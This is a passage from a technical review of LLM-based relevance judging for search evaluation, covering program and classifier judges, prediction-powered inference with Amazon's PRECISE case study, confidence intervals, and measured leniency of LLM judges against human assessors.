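With more labels, a team can train a small model for each topic. Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025) did this in *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*. They took monoT5, a model already trained to rank search results, and trained a separate copy further for each topic, using one assessor's labels. They wanted each copy to learn that assessor's habits, even though this makes it useless for any other topic.

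The classifiers were trained on 64 to 256 labels per topic from the 2020 Deep Learning collection. Their α against the remaining NIST labels was 0.81 to 0.88, compared with 0.32 to 0.58 for five LLMs with various prompts. Their labels also ranked the systems more accurately when the score covered the top 50 results. For the top ten, their advantage over the best LLMs was small and often not statistically significant.

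The high α partly reflects the test set. The share of relevant passages ranged from 0% to 100% across topics, so a method could score well by learning roughly how many passages each assessor accepted. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* reports an α of 0.68 for the 64-label classifiers on the 28 topics with more than 50 relevant passages.

Classifiers need these larger label sets. With 16 labels per topic, their α was lower than the programs' on all seven collections. On Robust 2004 it was 0.13, against 0.42 for the programs, because the classifiers accepted far too many documents. With 64 labels, the result depended on how the researchers chose the passages. The two methods did about equally well when the labels came from the top of a keyword search, but the classifiers did much better in the setting that Gienapp and colleagues used.

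Training takes 13 seconds per topic on a GPU and needs no paid model calls. The main expense is human labeling, since a single query with 65 intents would need 4,160 labels at 64 per intent.

### Ranking systems

The researchers also ranked the official TREC runs by nDCG over the first ten results, once with the programs' labels and once with the NIST labels. The table gives Kendall's τ between the two rankings.

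| Runs compared | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs, no labels | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| All runs, 16 labels per topic | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Ten best runs, no labels | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.24 |

Across all runs, the programs come close to the usual 0.9 minimum without labels and exceed it with 16 labels per topic. The ten best runs are much harder to rank. In 2022, the programs reversed 17 of the 45 pairs among these runs without labels and seven with 16.

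The programs are better at grading documents that nobody has judged. The researchers removed the judgments for passages that only one team had retrieved and had the programs grade those passages instead. With 16 labels per topic, the scores of that team's runs changed by less than 0.005 on average. Counting the same passages as non-relevant, the usual practice, changed the scores by 0.012 to 0.040. A team that keeps changing its search engine could reuse the programs on each new set of results.

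### Missed paraphrases and failed topics

The programs' largest error is missing good passages. Without labels, they gave a 0 to more than a quarter of the passages that NIST had given the top grade in the 2019 and 2020 collections. Sonnet did the same for 24% in 2019 and 17% in 2020.

For the query "what is cold bridging", every program looked for a phrase such as "cold bridge" or "thermal bridge". One passage explains that heat and cold cross a wall wherever there is no insulation, and calls these spots bridges. It uses none of the expected phrases, so the programs gave it 0. NIST and Sonnet gave it 2.

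These errors were concentrated in a few topics, with four topics a year accounting for at least 90% of the top-grade passages that the programs scored 0. In an intent-level evaluation, a failure like this would make one intent look unmet on every results page. BloomIntent's judge tends to err the other way, accepting pages that don't meet the intent.

The team would get little warning of poor agreement with NIST on a topic, because the share of documents on which the topic's three programs disagreed didn't predict it. Showing Opus 5.5 its programs' errors on the 16 labelled passages reduced the error rate on those passages from 9–12% to 3–4%, but α on other passages barely changed.

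The results also depend on having a strong model write the programs. When the open model gpt-oss-120b wrote them, α without labels was 0.34 to 0.49 on the first three collections.

### What this would cost for intents

The researchers didn't test the method on intents, so these estimates extrapolate from their cost per topic. If each of the 65 or so intents in one of Choi and colleagues' queries needs its own programs, the query would cost about $11 (65 × $0.17) to $32 (65 × $0.49). The upper figure is for prompts that each include 16 human labels, and it excludes the assessors' time.

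Sonnet 5.5 could grade ten results against each of the 65 intents for much less. At $0.60 to $2.00 per thousand labels, those 650 labels would cost $0.39 to $1.30. The actual cost would be somewhat higher, because each set of instructions would cover only ten results instead of 100.

Ten results per intent are far below the break-even point of 200 to 350 documents. Even if the search engine returned ten new results each time, a team would have to repeat the evaluation 20 to 35 times before the programs became cheaper. The labels are even harder to justify at this scale, because sixteen per intent is more than the ten results the team wanted to grade.

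Sharing programs between intents would reduce the cost, but when the researchers used a single program for all topics, α was only between −0.09 and 0.12. They didn't try sharing a program between closely related topics, which would be more like the intents of one query. Writing one program per intent instead of three would cut the cost by two thirds, to about $4 per query, and lower α by 0.02 to 0.04, but it would still cost more than Sonnet.

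Programs could save money where each intent has many pooled documents. For a nugget with 1,000 pooled documents, three programs would cost about $0.20, compared with $0.60 to $2.00 for a listwise Sonnet judge. Programs would also suit a team that checks a fixed list of intents against a constantly changing index, or one that labels large amounts of training data for a ranking system.

The programs' performance also depended on the type of intent. With 16 labels, they beat the classifiers by the most on queries about a named person or thing, such as "who sings monk theme song", where a good passage has to contain the name. They did worse than the classifiers on comparisons, such as the difference between a hotel and a motel. For "Hawaii honeymoon", a program could probably recognise pages about cheap packages by their wording. Reviews by couples would be harder to recognise, because a couple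 can describe their trip without using any particular word.

### One call for a page or for several intents

A team that doesn't need a label for every result can grade the page as a whole, as Choi and colleagues do. It must still choose whether to send each intent in its own call or all 65 together.

The estimates below assume that the instructions and the page take 2,000 tokens, each intent takes 20, and each verdict takes 15 with no reasoning.

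| Sonnet 5.5 grades one page against 65 intents | Cost |
|---|---|
| One call per intent | 27 cents |
| One call per intent, with the instructions and page cached | 3 cents |
| One call for all 65 intents | 1.6 cents |

With caching, the provider stores the part of the prompt that stays the same between calls. For Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic charges a twentieth of the normal price for that part each time a later call reuses it. The team has to put the page before the intent in the prompt, so that every call about that page starts with the same text. Caching removes most of the extra cost of separate calls, as long as the judge writes little. If the judge reasons at length, most of the cost would come from output tokens, which caching doesn't make cheaper.

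Separate calls also seem to be more accurate, at least with weak judges. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compares separate calls with a single call for judging a text against several criteria. The single call was less accurate in seven of eight settings. It also made a three-billion-parameter model more lenient, and the model's verdicts shifted with a criterion's position in the list. The effects were smaller for a larger model. A team that groups its intents should at least shuffle their order, so that the same ones don't always come last.

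Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found little reason to avoid grouping criteria into one call with current models. They ran judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on 5,003 human-labelled judgments of essays, chatbot replies and other texts. Grouping all the criteria reduced the cost by 18% to 45%, and the judges did about as well against a common reference model as with separate calls. None of the tests involved search results, and none of the texts had close to 65 criteria.

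The same study tests an even cheaper option, decision models, which take all the criteria in one request and return a probability for each permitted answer without writing text. One of them, Jev, costs $0.042 per million tokens, so judging 10,000 pages against 65 intents each would cost about $1.40. Separate cached calls to Sonnet 5.5 would cost about $300, and programs would cost at least $110,000.

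Jev was significantly less accurate than the LLM judges in four of 27 comparisons and significantly more accurate in four others. Rao and Callison-Burch used the three judges to simulate letting Jev handle the easy cases and sending the uncertain ones to an LLM. This gained at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge. The LLMs gave the same wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts on Jev's most confident errors, so a team would learn more by having people check a sample of those verdicts.

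## PRECISE at Amazon: a few human labels to correct many automatic ones

ExecJudges uses human labels to show a judge how one assessor grades. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) instead leaves the judge unchanged and uses the labels to measure and correct the error in its average. Amazon used PPI to compare three versions of a shopping search with only two hours of expert labelling.

### How the correction works

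In an invented example, an LLM judge labels 10,000 pairs of an intent and a results page and marks the intent as satisfied in 58% of them. People then label another 200 pairs, drawn at random from the same source, and mark 49% as satisfied. The judge marks 59% of those 200 as satisfied, ten points more than people did, so the team subtracts ten points from 58% and reports 48%.

For n gold cases and N cases that only the judge labels, the general formula is:

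estimate = λ × (judge's average over the N cases) + average over the n gold cases of (human label − λ × judge's label)

The weight λ (lambda) sets how much the judge counts. At λ = 1 the formula is the subtraction above, and at λ = 0 it is the plain average of the human labels. The same formula can be rearranged:

estimate = human average on the gold cases + λ × (judge's average on the N cases − judge's average on the gold cases)

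In the example this gives 49 + (58 − 59) = 48. The rearranged version shows that the judge's scores serve only to estimate whether the gold cases were easier or harder than the rest, and here they were slightly easier.

The estimate is unbiased because both sets come from the same source. The judge's average differs between them only by chance, so the difference in brackets averages zero over repeated draws. This holds however wrong the judge is, and for any λ fixed in advance. If a judge accepted every page, the difference would always be zero and the estimate would equal the human average.

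*Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (Hofer, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) shows the benefit on simulated data for a question-answering system with a true success rate of 73.3%. The 95% confidence interval from 100 human labels runs from about 65% to 82%. The interval from 5,000 automatic labels is much narrower, but it centres on 70% and nearly excludes the true rate. The PPI interval, which uses both sets of labels, is much narrower than the human one and contains the true rate.

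### When the judge's labels add nothing

The gold cases provide the estimate of the judge's error, and a small gold set makes that estimate imprecise. When N is very large, the uncertainty of the final estimate for a given gold set size depends only on how much (human label − λ × judge's label) varies from case to case. This difference is nearly constant when the judge's labels closely track the human ones, but subtracting a poor judge's labels adds noise.

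The λ that minimises the uncertainty is:

best λ = covariance of human and judge labels / [variance of judge labels × (1 + n/N)]

With this λ and a large N, n human labels give as precise an estimate as n / (1 − r²) human labels would on their own, where r is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones.

| Correlation r between judge and people | What 100 human labels are worth |
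|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.8 | 278 |
| 0.9 | 526 |

The counts that Choi and colleagues published for satisfaction give r = 0.45. With the best λ, 0.46, 100 expert labels plus the judge's labels would give an estimate about as precise as 126 expert labels alone, no matter how many pairs the judge labelled. With λ = 1, adding the judge's labels would make the estimate less precise, with a variance 8% higher than from the expert labels alone.

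A team doesn't know the best λ and has to estimate it from the same few gold labels. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for normally distributed data, PPI with an estimated λ beats the human labels alone only if r is above 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.19 for 30 gold labels and 0.10 for 100. Most LLM judges exceed this threshold, but a judge that is nearly useless for one kind of intent would fall below it there.

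If a team uses the same gold labels to choose λ and to compute the confidence interval, the interval is always narrower than the one from human labels alone, even when the estimate is worse. In a test on protein data with 20 gold labels and r = 0.81, the "95%" intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. Mani and colleagues recommend splitting the gold labels in half, choosing λ on one half and computing the estimate on the other, then swapping the halves and averaging the two estimates. With this method, the minimum r for 30 labels rises to 0.28.

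### From single products to a score per query

Search adds a complication because people label single documents, while the team wants a score for each query. *PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) uses Precision@K, the share of the top K results that are relevant.

The LLM judge reads a query and a product and labels the product relevant or irrelevant. It also picks one of six phrases for its confidence, from "About Even" to "Almost Certain". The method converts each phrase to a number between 0.5 and 1, then subtracts that number from 1 if the label was "irrelevant", to get the probability that the product is relevant. It then adjusts these probabilities to fit the gold labels while keeping their order.

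To score a query, the method lists every pattern of relevant and irrelevant results and averages the patterns' scores, weighted by each pattern's probability. Only the top K results affect the score, so there are 2^K patterns, or 16 for the top four, even in a catalogue of millions of products. The table shows two products that the judge considers relevant with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5.

| Pattern | Probability | Precision@2 |
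|---|---|---|
| Both relevant | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 1 |
| Only the first | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Only the second | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0 |

The weighted average is 0.45 + 0.225 + 0.025 = 0.70. This equals the plain average of 0.9 and 0.5, and the weighted and plain averages always match for Precision@K. The list of patterns is therefore unnecessary for this score, though it would matter for scores that aren't simple averages.

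The important step is treating each query as the unit, with one human score and one judge score. The method then applies the PPI formula to those scores.

### What the judge added to 30 labelled queries

Divekar and Majumder tested the method on ESCI, a public set of difficult Amazon shopping queries with human labels, so they could compute the true answer. They kept only the products labelled "exact" or "irrelevant" and dropped the ambiguous grades in between. This makes the judge's task easier than in real search, since LLM judges do worst on middle grades.

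They then pretended to have human labels for only 30 queries and let a judge label 60,000 others. The true Precision@4 was 89.7%. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the estimate, here in percentage points. The third column gives the number of human-labelled queries that would produce the same standard error.

| Judge | Standard error | Equivalent human-labelled queries | Judging cost |
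|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.45 | 30 | None |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 3.50 | 48 | $946 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 3.86 | 40 | $79 |
| Jina Turbo, a small ranking model | 4.26 | 33 | Under $5 |

Using Claude 3 Sonnet to judge 60,000 queries was about as useful as having humans label 18 more. Each query has four products, so the $946 spent replaced about 72 human labels. That is about $13 per label replaced, which is poor value.

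Almost all of that spending was unnecessary. In theory, judging ten queries for every gold query gives 91% of the possible reduction in variance, and judging 100 gives 99%. Divekar and Majumder recommend 100, which here means 3,000 judged queries. At that number, the standard error with Claude 3 Sonnet was 3.67, and the judging would cost about $47 at the same price per query.

The paper's figures for different amounts of judging are noisy, though. One table gives Sonnet's standard error at 60,000 queries as 3.50, and another gives it as 4.45, the same as with no judge. The second table also shows the error growing as the judge labels more queries, which shouldn't happen. The published distributions come from 50 random gold sets, which is only enough to measure a standard error to within about 10%. The broad result, a moderate gain from a good judge and very little from a weak one, agrees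 with the theory, but the figures don't support finer comparisons.

### What newer judges would change

The Claude 3 models date from 2024, and judging has become much cheaper since. At the current prices worked out for ExecJudges, the 12,000 labels for 3,000 queries would cost about $16 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and under $1 with Haiku 5.5. Letting the model reason first, as Amazon's prompt did, would cost more, but human time would still be the main expense.

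Better judges would help less than the price drop suggests, because the gain depends on r, and agreement with people rose only from an α of 0.53 for GPT-4o to 0.56 for Sonnet 5.5 in the ExecJudges tests. If we treat these α values as correlations, 100 human labels would be worth about 139 with GPT-4o and 146 with Sonnet 5.5.

Disagreement between people also limits the gain. Two of BloomIntent's experts agreed at a κ of about 0.58. If each gold label came from one such expert, even unlimited labels from a second expert would make 100 gold labels only as useful as about 150. A judge that learns the labellers' habits, as in ExecJudges, could do better.

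*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which presents a software library for these methods, describes a better judge as a multiplier on human labels, not a replacement for them. The multiplier is often below two with today's judges when human labels are as inconsistent as they are in search.

### Choosing between three versions of a search

Amazon used PRECISE in a real Indian shopping application, where resellers order goods for customers who aren't used to buying online. Many of their queries are in Hinglish, Hindi written in Latin letters and mixed with English, and the search engine handled them badly. The team used Claude 3 Sonnet to rewrite queries before the search. Version 1 translated the queries into English and fixed mistakes. Version 2 also kept terms such as "kurti" (a type of tunic) that appear untranslated in the catalogue.

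The team had to decide before the Diwali sale and had no regular annotators. It sampled about 8,500 queries of medium popularity. Within two hours, experts labelled the top four results for 100 of them, and the judge labelled the other 8,400. The table shows estimated Precision@4, with partial matches counted as irrelevant. The team shifted the published figures to hide the real values, so only the differences between versions are meaningful.

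| Basis of the estimate | Production search | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 human-labelled queries only | 61.1% | 65.7% | 63.6% |
| Judge only, average probability | 74.9% | 77.4% | 77.6% |
| Judge only, yes/no verdicts | 82.0% | 84.0% | 84.3% |
| PRECISE (λ = 0.95) | 55.3% | 60.3% | 59.4% |

In an A/B test, version 1 raised daily sales by 4.07% over the production search, and version 2 raised them by 1.74%. Version 2 also lowered the click-through rate on Hinglish queries by 1.54%. Amazon launched version 1.

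Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, says that the uncorrected labels could not distinguish the versions and that the correction solved this. The table supports this in part. The judge's labels alone scored both new versions two to three points above the production search, but they did not separate the two new versions and slightly favoured the wrong one.

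The correction removed a large error. The judge's prompt counted partial matches as relevant, but the human standard here didn't, so the uncorrected scores were far too high.

It is much less clear that the 8,400 automatic labels helped the decision. The 100 human-labelled queries already gave the order that the A/B test confirmed for the top one, two and four results. PRECISE gave that order only for the top four. It put version 2 ahead by 0.2 points for the top one and 0.1 points for the top two.

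The margin at the top four is also small, at 0.9 points. The paper gives no confidence intervals for this test, but the error on ESCI was 3.5 points with 30 gold queries and would shrink to about 1.9 with 100, still about twice the margin. Comparing the versions on the same queries reduces the error, though probably not enough to make the margin convincing. Divekar and Majumder write in one place that their estimates predicted version 1 would win, and in another that version 2 had looked better offline.

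A team comparing two versions can apply PPI directly to the difference between their scores. For each gold query, people label the results of both versions, and the human score of one minus that of the other replaces the human label in the formula. The same difference in the judge's scores replaces the judge's label. Queries that are easy or hard for both versions then add little noise. This also corrects the error when the judge scores one version more leniently than the other, as the biased judge in the first section did.

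### Intervals for single queries

PPI gives a confidence interval for an average, but not for a single query. *Reliable Confidence Intervals for Information Retrieval Evaluation Using Generative A.I.* (Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues, 2024) compares it with conformal risk control, which can give both kinds of interval.

The judge has to give a probability for every grade. Suppose it gives a document a 50% chance of grade 0, 30% of grade 1 and 20% of grade 2, so the expected grade is 0.7. To get an optimistic grade, the method removes some probability from the lowest grades and rescales the rest. Removing 30 percentage points from grade 0 raises the expected grade to 1.0. Removing 30 percentage points from the top grades instead gives a pessimistic grade of 0.29.

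Scoring the whole results list with the optimistic grades gives an upper limit, and scoring it with the pessimistic grades gives a lower limit. The method then uses the gold queries to decide how much probability to remove, so that the true score falls between the limits as often as the team requires. The limits are further apart when the judge is less certain.

Oosterhuis and colleagues tested both methods on two TREC collections with Flan-UL2, an open model. The model rated search results too highly. On the Deep Learning collection, a standard keyword search scored 12.9 with the model's labels and 8.3 with human labels.

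| Labelled queries needed for 95% intervals to be reliable | Deep Learning | Robust 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | At least 40 | About 100, not quite reliable |
| PPI | Under 20 | Under 40 |
| Conformal risk control | Under 30 | Under 50 |

The PPI intervals became reliable with fewer labels partly because they were wide. On the Deep Learning collection, they were wider than those from human labels alone. The researchers used PPI without a λ, which is equivalent to λ = 1, and the judge was weak. Conformal risk control gave the narrowest intervals on both collections.

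The conformal intervals for single queries also contained the true score 95% of the time, but they were wide with the real judge. They were narrower for queries where the judge predicted a poor score, so its predictions of poor scores were more reliable than its predictions of good ones. BloomIntent's judge showed the same pattern.

The method's safety margin requires at least 20 gold queries for a 95% interval on a single query. With fewer than 60, the limits must be wide enough to include every gold query. The 95% is an average across all queries, so the intervals could miss far more often on one kind of query, such as comparisons.

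The method offers little for a single yes-or-no intent, because it can only return "satisfied", "unsatisfied" or "could be either". BloomIntent's judge was wrong on 21% of its "unsatisfied" verdicts and 33% of its "satisfied" ones, so to be right 95% of the time, the method would have to answer "could be either" for most intents.

### Correcting a share with known error rates

An older method needs no new human labels if the team already knows how often the judge is wrong. Lee and colleagues recommend it for LLM judges. It rearranges the earlier equation for the share that BloomIntent's judge would report:

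true share = (judge's share − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

The true-positive and false-positive rates are the shares of satisfied and unsatisfied intents that the judge accepts, here 81.2% and 36.2%. BloomIntent's judge called 57.6% of the pairs satisfied, so:

true share = (0.576 − 0.362) / (0.812 − 0.362) = 0.214 / 0.450 = 48%

This is the experts' own figure, but it doesn't test the method, because the error rates came from the same pairs.

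Dividing by 0.45 more than doubles any error in the numerator. The table shows the effect when a team estimates everything from 100 gold pairs. The figures are calculated using BloomIntent's counts, assuming independent pairs and a very large number of automatic labels.

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | 5.0 points |
| PPI with λ = 1 | 5.2 points |
| PPI with the best λ | 4.4 points |
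| Correction by error rates | 9.8 points |

With a small gold set, correcting the judge's labels by its error rates gives an estimate about twice as uncertain as one from the gold set alone. The method makes sense only when a large earlier study measured those rates and the team can assume they still hold.

The estimate depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose the judge again accepts 57.6% of pairs, but its false-positive rate on a new results page design is 25%. The true share is then 58%, but a team using the old rate would report 48%.

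Hofer and colleagues propose another correction for judges that choose from a few fixed answers. It multiplies the share of "satisfied" verdicts that people confirm by how often the judge gives that verdict, does the same with the share of "unsatisfied" verdicts that people overturn, and adds the two results. For BloomIntent this is 0.67 × 0.576 + 0.21 × 0.424, which is again 48%.

The two corrections agree on the old data but can differ widely on new data. If the search engine changes and the judge now accepts 70% of pairs, the error-rate formula gives 75% and Hofer and colleagues' method gives 53%. The formula assumes that the judge still accepts satisfied and unsatisfied intents at the same rates as before, which is plausible if the engine has simply improved. Hofer and colleagues' method assumes that a "satisfied" verdict is still right 67% of the time, but that share would rise with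 a better engine. Their method therefore needs fresh gold labels from the new engine.

### Labels from the same query are not independent

A team can use PPI for intents by replacing PRECISE's top four products with a query's intents. Each query's score is then the share of its intents that the results page satisfies. The main risk is overestimating how much information the labels contain.

A results page that is good for one intent is often good for others, so the labels for one query tend to be alike. Suppose a team labels m intents for each query, each label has variance σ², and any two labels from the same query have a correlation of ρ. The sum of the m labels has a variance of mσ² from the labels themselves and m(m − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. Dividing by m² gives the variance of their average:

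variance = (σ² / m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the labels were uncorrelated, the variance would be σ²/m. The factor in brackets is called the design effect, and dividing the number of labels by it gives the number of independent labels that would carry the same information.

Choi and colleagues' experts labelled 1,664 pairs from 180 queries, an average of 9.2 per query. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 8.2 × 0.3 = 3.5, and the 1,664 pairs contain as much information as about 480 independent ones.

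| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Independent pairs with the same information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1,664 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 912 |
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 479 |
| 0.5 | 5.1 | 325 |
| 1 | 9.2 | 180 |

At ρ = 0.3, the 95% interval around the experts' 48% is about 4.5 points either way, compared with 2.4 points if the pairs were independent.

Choi and colleagues don't publish the labels by query, so 0.3 is a guess. The ESCI results suggest it isn't too high. With 30 queries and four products each, the standard error was 4.45 points, compared with about 2.8 if the 120 labels had been independent. This implies a design effect of about 2.6 and a ρ of about 0.5 between products for the same query. Intents differ from products, but they also share a page.

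A team can avoid the mistake by treating the query as the unit, as PRECISE does, and computing uncertainty from the variation between queries. The n in Mani and colleagues' condition is then the number of gold queries, not the number of labels.

### How to choose the gold pairs

Adding queries helps more than adding intents per query, but an assessor has to read a new results page for each query. If reading a page takes two minutes, judging each intent takes another 20 seconds, and ρ is 0.3, ten hours of work would produce the following.

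| Intents per query | Queries | Labels | Independent labels with the same information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 257 | 257 | 257 |
| 4 | 180 | 720 | 379 |
| 10 | 112 | 1,120 | 303 |
| 20 | 69 | 1,380 | 206 |

About four intents per query is best under these assumptions. The exact number matters less than avoiding the extremes.

The team should draw queries at random, then intents at random within each query. Central intents, which Choi and colleagues used for their check, may be easier to judge than unusual ones, so the error measured on them might not apply to all of a query's intents.

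A team can check a larger share of the intents that the judge flagged, where most failures are, as long as it also checks some of the others and weights the labels to correct for the difference. Suppose it checks one in five of BloomIntent's flagged pairs and one in 20 of the others. The plain average of the human labels would give a satisfaction rate of 33%. Weighting each flagged pair by 5 and each of the others by 20 restores the true 48%.

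*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses such weights to rank chatbots on platforms that use earlier votes to choose which pairs of models to show people. In its simulations, combining a judge with the weighted votes reduced evaluation costs by up to 53%. The paper also proves that with an imperfect judge, a platform can't reduce its random sampling to zero and still have reliable intervals. A team that checks only flagged intents has the same problem, because it would never learn how often the judge wrongly accepts a page.

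### Coverage scores

PRECISE's list of patterns assumes that the judge's probabilities for different documents are independent. This matters for subtopic recall, where a single document is enough to cover an intent, but not for Precision@K or the share of intents that a page satisfies, because both are simple averages.

Suppose the judge assigns each of 20 documents a 5% chance of covering an intent. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one covers it is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. If the documents are near-copies, they all cover it or none do, and the probability is 5%. Divekar lists rankings that depend on diversity as a case where the independence assumption may fail.

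The PPI estimate would still be unbiased. The judge's coverage score would be too high by a similar amount on the gold queries and on the rest, so the correction would remove the error. But a poor coverage score also correlates less with the human score, so the judge would do less to reduce the estimate's variance.

The bigger obstacle is the time it takes people to make the gold labels. Computing subtopic recall for one query with 16 nuggets and 20 documents may require 320 human decisions. At 10 to 27 seconds each, 100 gold queries would take 89 to 240 hours. Assessors could save time on well-covered nuggets by stopping once they found each one, but they would still have to read all 20 documents to confirm that a nugget was missing.

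### Gold labels that go out of date

The correction is valid only if the gold queries come from the same source as the others. Divekar warns that drift over time can break this condition. Searches before Diwali differ from those in March, and a redesigned page or a new version of the judge can suddenly change the error rate. If the judge scored ten points too high on the old gold set but now scores only two points too high, the corrected score will be eight points too low, and its confidence interval won't reflect this error.

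A team that tracks a score from week to week therefore regularly needs new gold labels, drawn at random from current queries. Bing's weekly relabelling serves a similar purpose. When the judge or the page changes, the team should start a new gold set instead of adding to the old one, because the average error across both sets would be wrong for each.

A 95% interval is meant for one look at the data. A team that checks every day and acts as soon as a score seems to drop will have a false alarm rate well above 5%. The library in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* includes a version of PPI whose intervals remain valid however often the team looks. These intervals are wider than ordinary ones for the same number of labels, so daily monitoring needs a larger gold set than a single comparison.

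## Where LLM labels mislead: leniency, misleading text and shared models

PRECISE can remove a judge's average error, but only for a team that has fresh gold labels. Many teams skip them because the judge already agrees well with people, as measured by κ or the ranking of systems. Such averages can hide overly generous grades, grades that depend more on a document's wording than its content, and a preference for search systems built on language models.

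### How generous the judges are

Arabzadeh and Clarke report that UMBRELA gave the top grade to 3,063 passages in the TREC Deep Learning collections for 2019 to 2021, 26% more than the 2,429 that received it from NIST assessors. The assessors called 17,376 passages irrelevant, 16% more than UMBRELA's 14,961. The 3,063 figure may be a copying error, because *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) lists exactly the same number of passages that the assessors graded "related" in 2021. Even if it is an error, it is plausible that UMBRELA gave more top grades than the assessors, since it was also more generous than they were in the 2024 RAG track.

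An LLM judge's leniency depends heavily on the model and the prompt. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models with three prompts on 4,222 passages from the 2021 and 2022 collections. NIST assessors had judged 33% of the passages relevant. The table shows the share that some of the models labelled relevant.

| Model | Prompt asks only for a grade | Prompt asks for an explanation too | Prompt adapted from Thomas and colleagues |
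|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 38% | 41% |
| GPT-4 | 53% | 31% | 57% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 61% | 50% | 71% |
| Llama 3 70B | 63% | 59% | 67% |
| Command R+ | 84% | 70% | 78% |

With the shortest prompt, GPT-4o labeled almost exactly as many passages relevant as the assessors did, but not the same ones. The assessors disagreed with 31% of its "relevant" labels and 16% of its "not relevant" ones. An LLM judge can therefore match the assessors' total and still be unreliable about which passages are relevant.

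These models date from 2023 and 2024. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models, with three to eight billion parameters, on the 2019 and 2020 collections. On a four-grade scale, the models graded 45% to 67% of passages higher than the assessors did and 5% to 12% lower. On yes/no labels, the models' labels were too high for 19% to 45% of passages and too low for 2% to 11%. Most errors on the four-grade scale were mild, with a passage that should have received 0 getting a 1 or a 2.

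Having a person check the labels that the model is unsure about was not an effective way to catch these errors for the models that Yu and colleagues tested. Qwen-3-8B gave its answer an average probability of 0.977 when it correctly called a 2019 passage relevant and 0.976 when it wrongly called one relevant.

Errors were easier to detect when models were asked which of two passages was better. Yu and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, and the model's choice changed with the order in 24% to 45% of pairs. When the choice stayed the same, it was right 85% to 93% of the time. The models often failed to distinguish the passages but seldom consistently preferred the worse one. A team comparing two results pages for one intent could ask in both orders and treat a changed answer as no verdict.

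Some judges are too strict. *LLMs as Assessors* tested GPT-4o-mini on Wikipedia articles from INEX, an older evaluation campaign. For the 2009 topics, it accepted only 57% of the relevant articles, but it also accepted 19% of the non-relevant articles that search systems had ranked in their top 100. At those rates, it would report too many relevant articles whenever fewer than about 31% of the articles it judged were relevant (0.19 / (0.19 + 0.43)). Few documents are relevant to any one intent, so even a strict judge can inflate an intent's score.

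All these comparisons assume that the assessor was right. Mansour, Culpepper and colleagues (2026) questioned this for podcast transcripts in *Revisiting Human-vs-LLM judgments using the TREC Podcast Track*. They had five LLMs relabel 18,284 segments from the 2020 and 2021 tracks, using a prompt that asked the models to be strict. In 2021, all five models gave a grade of 2 or 3 to 1,014 segments (11%) that the assessor had graded 0. The reverse happened 28 times.

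Three search researchers then judged 22 of the segments on which the assessor and most of the models had given opposite extreme grades. The researchers' labels agreed well with the models' (α between 0.71 and 0.86) and very badly with the assessor's (between −0.55 and −0.77). The selection partly explains the negative values, since anyone who agreed with the models on these segments had to disagree with the assessor. The sample is tiny and comes from the worst disagreements, so it can't show who is right in ordinary cases, but it does suggest that some apparent leniency is assessor error. If so, the low τ between the LLM and human rankings of the 2021 systems (0.41 to 0.62, against 0.79 to 0.85 for 2020) may partly reflect errors in the human labels.

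### Which scores survive generous grades

The Brazilian legal collection NormasTCU has four expert labels for most documents, so it gives a better reference than a single assessor's labels. Fernandes and colleagues tested three models with two prompts each. On a scale from 0 to 2, the models' labels averaged 0.08 to 0.52 higher than the experts' mean. The researchers then ranked 15 search systems with each set of labels and compared each ranking with the one from the experts' averaged labels.

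| Score | τ for the six sets of LLM labels | τ for each expert alone |
|---|---|---|
| Precision in the top 10 | 0.79 to 0.87 | 0.67 to 0.90 |
| Recall in the top 10 | 0.77 to 0.85 | 0.16 to 0.92 |
| nDCG over the top 10 | 0.81 to 0.92 | 0.54 to 0.94 |
| MRR (based on the rank of the first relevant result) | 0.83 to 0.94 | 0.77 to 0.92 |

Most of the LLM rankings reached a τ of 0.9 on nDCG and MRR, but none did on precision or recall. The systems were so close on precision, with between 1.4 and 1.9 relevant documents in the top ten, that a few wrong labels could reorder them. GPT-5 mini with the simpler prompt made this worse by labeling 597 of the 812 documents at least partly relevant, twice as many as the experts did. The exact τ values are uncertain because there were only 46 queries and eight of the 15 systems were variants of one keyword method.

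The size of a model's bias was a poor predictor of its ranking agreement. DeepSeek-V3.2 with the simpler prompt had the smallest bias (0.08) but the lowest τ on nDCG (0.81), while GPT-5 mini had a bias of 0.47 and a τ of 0.92.

The experts' results look worse than they should because one expert skipped 87 documents and another skipped 99, and these two had the lowest recall. Still, a single expert's labels aren't a safe standard either.

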